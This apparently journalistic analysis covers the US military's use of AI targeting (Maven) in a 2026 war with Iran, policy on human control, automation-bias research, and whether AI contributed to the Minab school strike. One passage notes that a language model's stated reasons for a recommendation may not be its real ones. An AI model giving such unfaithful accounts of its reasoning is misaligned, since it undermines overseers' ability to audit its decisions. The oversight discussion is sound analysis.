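Trump's memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which does not guarantee that a person will approve each strike. It also orders officials to produce standard testing methods within 120 days. Its accountability paragraph makes commanders responsible for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. The memorandum covers civilians in a war zone in more general language about obeying the law and conducting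 precise operations that minimise harm.

According to the privacy group EPIC, the same memorandum rescinded a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that emphasised human rights and civil liberties in national security uses of AI. The older rules were not very strict, because agencies could waive safeguards that created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", as the Brennan Center noted.

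Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona worried that the 90-day deadline would weaken the directive. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also asked which staff were responsible for reducing the risk such systems pose to civilians. He wanted answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS he had heard nothing. Senate Democrats had written to Hegseth in March to ask whether AI had helped select targets in the Minab school strike.

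The most detailed proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which the committee finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the systems it covers to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Yet it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

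One provision of the draft would cover more than Directive 3000.09 does. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Maven helps plan attacks, so the provision would apply to it even if Maven is not a weapon. But neither the draft nor the directive defines the phrase, and the draft becomes law only if Congress passes it.

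The requirement for records may do more. If Maven stored every input, every recommendation and every change a person made, investigators could see what an officer knew before approving a strike. Recording the "logic" would be harder for a language model, because the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check the systems, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

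The committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted as part of the draft. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly had their own proposals. Gillibrand's also included a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which the committee left out.

The general principle also has support outside the Democratic Party. In a letter to the two armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, quoted Vice President JD Vance as saying that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". It is harder to settle what such a decision must involve. Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September warned Congress that human approval may not amount to control when AI shortens the time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may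 move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### The case for the present practice

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that people should distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. He said the military has long used automation in targeting, and that what matters is whether commanders keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. On this view, a program that proposes targets supports the kill chain but does not control it.

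Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI in target selection because his staff had too few analysts to process all the information they collected and were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor". AI could also help protect civilians, since the unread material might include the only video that shows families going into a building. But software will help with this only if someone sets it to look for signs of civilians, and officers under orders to find launchers may not do so.

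Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who studies military technology, argues that AI makes people more important in war. In an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026), he writes that AI improves prediction, but people still have to decide what to predict and what to do about it. He notes that American forces made grave targeting errors long before they had today's AI, including the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In the 1988 case, the Navy's investigation found that crew members reported the airliner was descending although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing, so removing the computers would not have prevented the mistake.

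### The case against it

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) accepts that AI can give commanders a fuller picture, but is concerned about the gap between what a system can do and the rules for how people use it. Chatham House recommends that armed forces write rules against over-reliance on AI without waiting for a treaty, which it considers unlikely soon.

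This challenges Deptula's distinction at its weakest point. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds has the same formal authority as one who looks at the evidence and rejects one in five, but only the second is plainly in control. Deptula's standard of "appropriate human judgment" would presumably rule out the first officer's behaviour, but neither his account nor the directive gives a way to detect it.

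The Brennan Center cites reports from 2024 that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and about 30 percent in snow. Those figures are too old to show how well the system worked in Iran, but they show how much its performance can change with conditions. The centre also cites press investigations which reported that Israeli analysts failed to corroborate AI recommendations in Gaza, partly because they were under intense pressure to approve them quickly. Lindsay thinks Israel's permissive rules of engagement probably mattered more there than trust in machines. Both accounts can be true, because an officer whose rules allow many civilian deaths has less reason to question a recommendation.

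In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), military AI specialist Noah Sylvia said commanders in the Iran war were "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly". If software lets a team prepare targets in half the time, its commander can use the time saved to check them more carefully or to prepare twice as many. The law requires feasible checks, but the daily number of targets is much easier to see and to praise at a press briefing than the quality of those checks.

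### What experiments show about automation bias

How well human review works depends partly on how often people notice a machine's mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students using it followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

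Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier and colleagues, 1998) describes a simulator study of 25 airline pilots, who missed roughly half of the automation failures the researchers had planted. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire eventually shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two-thirds later remembered a second sign of fire that never existed. The sample was small, but the pilots were experienced and were doing a version of their own job.

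*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) examined a decision closer to the one at issue here. Participants had to tell enemies from civilians in images, then decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to little better than chance. The participants were untrained civilians who saw each image only briefly and had no other source to consult, and no lives were at stake.

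*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or a computer. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This is a reason to train officers properly, since a short introduction may leave them with just enough knowledge to over-rely on AI. In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors of over-reliance when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance.

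These error rates do not apply directly to CENTCOM, whose staff have more training than the students and usually more time than the pilots. Several people, including a lawyer, may also examine a target before a strike, but this is less of a safeguard if they all read the same screen. Both professionals and students checked less when a machine was usually right, so that finding is the most likely to apply to CENTCOM.

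The Pentagon could measure the effect in an exercise by putting known errors, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, among the targets for review and counting how many get through. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. No results from a test like this are public for Maven. If software proposed 1,000 targets and 50 were wrong, reviewers who caught 90 percent of the errors would let 5 through. If they followed wrong advice as often as the students did, they would let about 32 through.

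### How much time is there for each target?

CENTCOM doesn't publish how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so the time they had for each one is unknown. If there were 20 reviewers, the size of the team in the 18th Airborne Corps exercise, and each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have 240 hours a day in total. Divided among 1,000 targets, roughly the number that American forces struck on the first day, that would be about 14 minutes of one reviewer's time per target.

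| Assumption | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, one reviewer each | 14.4 |
| 1,000 targets, two reviewers each | 7.2 |
| 340 targets, the average for the campaign | 42 |
| 340 targets, with four rejected proposals for each one approved | 8.5 |

The last row includes the work of rejecting bad suggestions, which a count of strikes leaves out. None of the four rows allows time for meals, briefings or shift handovers.

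The first day was probably less hurried than it looks in the table, because staff had vetted many of its targets before the war. If 800 of the 1,000 needed only a five-minute check that nothing had changed, those checks would take 4,000 minutes and leave 52 minutes for each of the other 200. Targets found during the fighting are harder to fit in because they come up at irregular times. Only ten of the 20 reviewers are on duty at any moment, so if 60 possible launchers appear within an hour, they have ten minutes for each if they drop all other work.

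Fourteen minutes may be enough to recognise a missile launcher on an open road but far too little to find out who uses a building in a town. More time also helps only if the reviewer has new information, because someone who spends 42 minutes rereading the same outdated record will reach the same wrong conclusion as someone who spends two.

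## Did AI contribute to the strike on the school in Minab?

American forces bombed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab because an intelligence record still marked the building as a military target, about ten years after Iran had walled it off from the base next door. There is little evidence that AI created that record or picked the school. But officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review say overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. By their account, some staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag bad records, but it didn't flag this one.

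### The strike and the death toll

Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. and phoned parents to collect their children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing. Many pupils were still waiting when the missiles hit. The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, but one father said in Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was standing outside when the first explosion knocked him down. An injured teacher remembered it happening at around 11:16.

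At least two missiles hit the school and a neighbouring pharmacy, according to Airwars (2026). A Red Crescent doctor said the principal moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area. Other missiles struck the base next door, and a video shows that at least one of them was a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that neither Israel nor Iran has. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite pictures and videos that a precision strike had damaged the school. If so, the missiles hit where they were aimed, and the mistake happened before launch.

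The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though early reports called it a girls' school. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of Guard officers at the base, and others were local children, many from the Baluch minority.

On the day of the strike, the governor of Minab said that 51 pupils had died, and by the next day state media put the toll at around 150. In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, but state media settled on 168. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor lowered the count to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and treats 168 as the upper limit.

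The counts of 156 and 157 aren't fully independent, because Airwars checked the prosecutor's names against other sources. Still, Airwars found independent support for nearly all the names, and the prosecutor had no obvious reason to report a lower number than the one his government was using as a slogan. Doctors could not at first identify about 40 percent of the bodies, which may be why the figures in March were higher.

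### How the American account changed

Reuters (2026) reported on 5 March that an internal military investigation had found that American forces were likely responsible. Two days later, President Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran". On 9 March he said he didn't know enough about it, but wrongly suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating.

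The New York Times published the preliminary findings on 11 March. Officers at CENTCOM had created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which labelled the school building as a military target. But satellite pictures showed that Iran had fenced the building off between 2013 and 2016, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. Investigators had also examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the error. Officials told the newspaper that it was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and was probably a common human mistake.

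The Washington Post's sources were less certain about what the record contained. One said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and couldn't say whether officials had confused the two. An old map of the base would explain why someone took the school for a military building, but not why anyone called it a factory. ISNA, an Iranian news agency, described a workshop for furniture and household appliances in the school's large complex, so the factory label may have had some basis.

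*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the preliminary assessment led to a formal investigation. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom it hasn't named. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that on 19 May a US commander said the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, and that it was nearly finished. Admiral Cooper has also testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which is the closest CENTCOM has come to publicly accepting responsibility.

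The general had already submitted a first version of the report in April, and CENTCOM had kept it. Cohen reported for CNN in July (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that leaders had also not ordered a standard intelligence review. After a strike, the military assesses the damage in three stages. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two, which establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to determine what happened.

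CNN's sources suspected that senior leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment. In 2025 a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the DIA's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that the outside investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources said they could have. CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid a similar mistake.

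Trump's account kept changing. In late June he said he didn't think the United States had done it, because "there were missiles flying all over the place". In July he accepted that an American mistake was possible, but suggested that pictures of missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated". By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained the operation within a month of the American missile strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

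### What officials told Bloomberg

In September, Bloomberg published the fullest account so far of the internal review, based on officials who took part in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account at length in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. The officials listed AI as one of several causes, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures and staff cuts, although the newsletter's headline names only AI.

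American databases had listed the whole compound as a military site for years. By 2017, commercial satellite pictures appeared to show finished walls between the school and the base, with separate entrances. A 2018 picture showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, so the people who later prepared the target never received the correction. An official had given the Associated Press much the same account in the summer.

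Then, in the last days of February, an order came for an extensive attack. Staff had far less time to complete target lists than in earlier wars, and Maven let them do in minutes what used to take hours. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about sites like the one in Minab.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company gave Maven new functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed".

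On 15 October, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Bloomberg also said that the report itself finds an overreliance on AI. That is stronger evidence than the recollections of people who worked on the report, but it still comes from one news organisation's unnamed sources.

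Congress had been asking for the report since the spring. In a letter released by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), senators demanded the complete investigation and an unclassified version by 20 July. Sen. Kaine's office (2026) asked in another letter why planners had kept the school as a target despite an earlier intelligence warning to take it off the list. That may overstate the warning, since the press accounts describe an analyst recording a change in the site's use, not asking anyone to take it off the list.

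In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It said that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The mission's conclusion does not depend on what part AI played. The State Department said it did not consider the findings credible.

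The election has now passed, and at the start of December there was still no clear sign that the Pentagon had released its report.

### Did AI choose the school?

AI probably did not contribute to the strike by finding the site or classifying it as military. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who describe the compound as a deliberate target, likely on a list the United States had built up over decades. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if it hadn't already been on a target list. This fits Bloomberg's account of the databases. The mistake in the record predates any use of language models in Maven, and it is the kind people make when they stop checking a place they think they know.

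The evidence that AI contributed is thinner. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) said Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Erfan's much longer summary of the September investigation doesn't mention this. The Post wrote in March that Maven had "identified" the targets for Operation Epic Fury, but didn't say they included the school. It also reported that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and that it was unclear whether the school was among them.

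Both accounts could be right, because software can recommend a site that is already on a list. For example, if an officer asked for naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz that cruise missiles can reach, a program could search the database and return the Minab compound. The program would have recommended the site, but only by retrieving an entry that an analyst wrote years earlier.

Even that limited role could have mattered a great deal, because the school was full on the first morning of the war. The government was closing schools across Iran while the missiles were on their way or about to be launched. If the compound had been scheduled for the second day, the strike would probably have destroyed an empty building. So whatever put Minab in the opening attack helped to determine how many children died. It may have been a ranking in Maven or the decision to prioritize Iran's navy, which needed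 no software. None of the published accounts explains how planners chose the first day's targets.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely true, but it doesn't show whether AI contributed, since a person could have approved the strike with or without a proposal from Maven.

The Pentagon may not be able to tell from its own records whether AI contributed to the strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), which is about a different strike, quotes a US military spokesperson as saying there was "no way of knowing" whether the military had used AI in specific airstrikes. If that also applies to the strikes on Iran, investigators would have to rely heavily on what people remember.

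Some later accounts have attributed more to AI than their sources did. The Decoder wrote that Claude, inside Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Post had originally reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, and the 1,000 figure was the number American forces struck.

### Did AI fail to catch the mistake?

If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven failed to flag the record, but it is less clear that it malfunctioned. Palantir says the software was not meant to find faults in the intelligence. The company added this function afterwards, which suggests that Maven either lacked it in February or had only a weak version. Erfan treats the update as closing exactly the gap that the investigators found. The update does show that the function would have been useful, but companies also add safety features that nobody had previously asked for or paid for. The contract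 and the training given to CENTCOM's staff would show what Maven was supposed to do, but neither is public.

What Maven could have detected also depends on the data it had. If it received both the main database and the system that held the analyst's 2019 note, a program could have compared them and found that one described a military site and the other a school. If it received only the main database, there was no conflict to find, but it could still have warned that the entry was old or compared it with recent pictures. According to press accounts, the note never reached the main database, but the accounts don't specify whether Maven had access to the note. Ranking the targets again would not have helped, as the earlier example of the barracks showed, because ranking doesn't check whether the record is correct.

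CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. They did not say whether the platform was Maven or a separate system.

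This is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff were waiting for a warning they never received. Different people may be describing different parts of the process. A date alert shows only that a record is old, and officers who see such alerts on target after target may come to treat them as a formality. The staff who expected more from Maven may have wanted it to identify which old records were no longer accurate.

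Checking all of them might have been possible. If 600 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried an alert, and an analyst needed half an hour to compare each record with a new picture, the checks would have taken 300 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 25 people. These numbers are invented, and a proper check of a building in a town could take much longer. But the DIA and the NGA, which analyses satellite pictures, have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at headquarters like CENTCOM, and the military had been moving forces towards Iran for a month.

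Albergotti's sources thought that AI could have prevented the strike. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite images of a site, and it should detect changes such as walls, gates and a football pitch. Even an ordinary internet search might have been enough, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But human reviewers normally requested the computer comparison only after noticing an anomaly, so a reviewer who saw nothing odd about the Minab record had no reason to request one.

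### The cuts to civilian protection

People might also have caught the mistake, but the Pentagon had recently cut many of the staff responsible for doing so. On Hegseth's orders, it reduced the staff of its civilian-harm units by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the department, according to Bloomberg's investigation. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

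One of the offices that shrank was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had set up at Congress's direction in late 2022. Wes Bryant, who had led the center's assessments of civilian harm, said the cuts stopped its work on updating "no-strike" lists of protected sites. If the Minab school had been on one of those lists, planners would have had a second record that contradicted the first.

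Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there, so the cuts did not cause the gap. The school had been missing from the target developers' records for years, including some when the office was fully staffed. Ten people at CENTCOM could not have studied 1,000 targets closely in a few days either, but they could have done much more than one person. They could have concentrated on sites in towns, where schools are, and Minab would have had a fair chance of being among them.

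The cuts to the civilian-harm team make it harder to blame AI for the missing check. If nobody from the team looked at the site, the simplest reason is that the team had almost no staff left. The case for blaming AI would be stronger if the Pentagon had cut the staff because it expected software to do their work, but none of the accounts of the strike says so. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

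### Did trust in AI replace a human check?

This is the strongest of the claims against AI, because people who worked on the review reportedly reached the same conclusion. It also fits experiments on automation bias, which have found that people using a usually reliable aid often miss a problem when the aid gives no alarm. An officer who believes that Maven flags bad records is likely to assume that an unflagged record has been checked.

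The military's usual process gave several people a chance to check the target. Every entry in the DIA's target database has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. For the school, the responsible agency was probably either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts. When DIA data is old, officers are supposed to verify it with pictures or data from the NGA. Lawyers review the target, a senior commander approves it, and reviewers check it again in the last day or two before a strike.

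Trust in Maven could have caused the strike only if it led someone in this process to skip or shorten a check that would probably have found the school. Bloomberg's sources support part of this, since some staff expected a flag. The summaries don't show that any of these people handled the Minab record, or what they would have done without Maven. CNN's sources blame hurried commanders who ignored warnings, which an officer can do without trusting any software.

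The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a useful comparison. The CIA, working from old maps, mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". Apart from the software, the account of Minab is much the same, with an old record, overstretched staff and officers who thought that someone else had checked the target.

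Defense One (2026) went further in March, arguing that the strike indicates that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate the steps. That may well be true, but the strike alone can't show it, because the same error happened in 1999 without Maven, and this one had gone uncorrected for years when the pace was much slower. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more carefully that AI carried the faulty intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it, though AI did not necessarily create it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued, without mentioning speed, that using outdated intelligence itself showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

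The argument about speed is most convincing for the final days. The military could have corrected the record without fast software at any time between 2019 and the order to attack, but it didn't. Once the order came, staff had to get hundreds of targets ready at once. Without Maven, they might have prepared fewer targets or delayed some to the second or third day, which would have left more time for each. But commanders could also have asked for 1,000 targets anyway and accepted even less checking, since the opening attack on Iraq in 2003 was of comparable size without Maven.

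The sources' accounts also roughly match their interests. The officials who played down new technology in March spoke two days after the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a permanent programme. By September, anyone at CENTCOM who had handled the target had reason to say that the software should have warned them, and Palantir had reason to say that the software was never supposed to. The two sets of officials don't necessarily contradict each other, however, because those in March were explaining where the error came from, while those in September were explaining why nobody stopped it.

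On this evidence, trust in AI was probably one reason the last checks were weak, but there is no good way yet to tell whether the strike would have happened without it. A wrong record, ignored warnings and a nearly empty civilian-protection team may have been enough to cause the strike.

### What CENTCOM changed

CENTCOM has responded partly by using more AI. It made dozens of changes to Maven with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises a second Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also brought more open-source intelligence into targeting, which would include sources such as the business listings that mentioned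 the school, and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes directly address the mistake at Minab. A program can check its four-hundredth satellite picture as thoroughly as its first, and it can search public sources for every target instead of only the suspicious ones. Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, had told the Post that feeding current and accurate data into a model was the biggest challenge from the start.

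But the new functions could also strengthen the habit that Bloomberg's sources described. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have bad records and that human reviewers working alone catch half of them, missing 10. If software catches 8 of the 20 and the reviewers still check all the other targets, they catch half of the remaining 12, and only 6 bad records get through. If the reviewers check only the targets that the software flags, all 12 get through, which is more than with no software. In this invented example, the software has to catch more than half of the bad records before it can safely replace the reviewers' own checks. CENTCOM has published no figures on how many it catches.

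Maven also can't correct the military's main intelligence databases. If it flags a building as a school, a person still has to get the entry changed there. Otherwise the warning doesn't reach the database that contains the error, as happened with the analyst's note in 2019.

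## Did faster targeting bring the US closer to its war aims?

The bombing badly damaged Iran's missile industry and its conventional navy, and faster targeting probably helped with both. But in November, American officials thought Iran still had at least 1,500 ballistic missiles. Few ships were using the Strait of Hormuz, and inspectors could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was.

### Missiles and the factories behind them

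In April, Hegseth told reporters that the latest strikes had "finished completely destroying Iran's defense-industrial base" and that Iran could no longer build missiles, launchers or drones, according to *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026). A single working assembly line would contradict that claim. Admiral Cooper used a looser measure, which almost any serious damage would satisfy. He said the United States had met its military objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders, The Washington Institute reports.

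In November, US officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles. Even the lower figure is more than half the estimated prewar stockpile, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. A Western official told Bloomberg that Iran was making up to 50 more a month, about half its prewar rate. Seven months at that rate would add at most 350 missiles, so most of the arsenal must have survived the bombing. Iran also fired many missiles during the war, so the strikes destroyed fewer than the fall in the stockpile suggests.

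The officials had low confidence in their estimates, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* gives a minimum of 1,700 rather than 1,500. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst now at King's College London, told the Journal that such counts "can be extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

The strikes look more effective in Lamson's own research than in the missile count. By his count, American and Israeli attacks between 2024 and 2026 hit more than 40 sites in the ballistic missile industry, almost 20 that made cruise missiles and more than 20 that made drones. The attacks concentrated on bottlenecks such as guidance, propulsion and final assembly. Lamson (2026) concludes in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* that the damage was severe, and that Iran is probably assembling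 new missiles from parts it finished before the war. He thinks Iran could make hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones this way, but would have to rebuild its industry to replace the parts or develop better designs.

If he is right, Iran's output should fall as the parts run out, unless Iran can buy replacements. According to Croucher, it buys them through procurement agents, who put front companies, freight forwarders and foreign bank accounts between the original manufacturer and the Iranian factory. Stopping a shipment of carbon fibre at a port is a job for customs officers and sanctions lawyers, and faster targeting in Iran does little to help them.

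### The navy and the strait

Iran's conventional fleet suffered heavy losses early in the war, and on a narrow reading the United States largely achieved its naval aim. But Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* reports that Iran has turned to unmanned boats and underwater drones. Michael Connell of the US-based Center for Naval Analyses told the magazine that these are cheap and work well against unarmed merchant ships, and that Iran already had programmes to build them. In September, Iran also captured an American underwater drone, which its engineers may be able to copy.

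Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was far below its prewar level in September and early December, which doesn't support Trump's repeated claim that the strait is effectively under American control and open to ships that are not trading with Iran. About 138 ships a day passed through before the war. On 10 September seven did, and the average over ten days was 15, according to ship-tracking data in Reuters' *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows* (2026). At the start of December, crossings by ships with their transponders on were 6 percent of the prewar level, or about eight a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline*.

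The true number is higher, because some ships switch off their transponders to avoid attack. Tanker traffic rose in November even though attacks increased, according to Bloomberg's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026). So the strait is not fully closed, and the American blockade of Iranian ports accounts for some of the missing ships.

Iran relies partly on fear to control the Strait of Hormuz. According to *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026), the Revolutionary Guard reports almost daily that ships have hit mines, but naval experts doubt these claims. American forces have no target to strike when a captain stays away because of a mine that does not exist.

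### The nuclear aim

The US has made the least visible progress on its aim of denying Iran a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, says Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent needed for weapons. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA has been unable to verify this stock since June 2025, though its guidelines call for monthly checks. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said last year that Iran could build as many as ten bombs with this material if it decided to.

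Most of the known damage to Iran's nuclear programme happened before the 2026 war. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, except for one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the Isfahan plant that same month, and inspectors have never seen it. The IAEA says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

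The new war may have made inspection harder. Iran told the agency in November that it would not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks. But it had already been refusing access to the bombed sites before February, so the threats may only have given it a better excuse. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States joined Britain, France and Germany on 19 November in accusing Iran of "stonewalling". Washington has also offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests that its own intelligence has gaps. Maven cannot locate the uranium if none of its sources shows where it is.

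### The case that speed helped

The best evidence for fast targeting comes from the first two weeks of the war. Hegseth said that by 13 March Iranian missile fire had fallen by 90 percent and drone attacks by 95 percent. On 11 March, Cooper had said that AI helped American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Cooper did not say that AI had caused the drop, but one could easily argue that it did.

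Destroying a missile launcher early prevents it from firing on all the following days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran has 100 launchers and each fires one missile a day. If American forces find and destroy 10 percent of the remaining launchers each day, 35 are left after ten days, and Iran has fired about 650 missiles. If faster targeting raises the share to 20 percent, only 11 are left, and Iran has fired about 450. Maven also seems best suited to work like hunting moving launchers.

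Iran could also have fired less because bombs blocked the tunnels where it keeps its launchers, or because commanders decided to save missiles for a longer war. The November estimates are evidence against the explanation that Iran was running out of missiles. To tell the other explanations apart, analysts would need to know how many launchers survived and how many of those had missiles and crews ready.

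Suppressing missile fire is also not the same as destroying the missiles. It protected American forces and Gulf cities during the bombing, which mattered a great deal, but a launcher that stays hidden for five weeks can come out when the aircraft leave. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States exchanged strikes for nearly two weeks in July, and that the fighting reached as far as Jordan. Iran could evidently still strike beyond its borders.

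### The case that leaders mistook speed for victory

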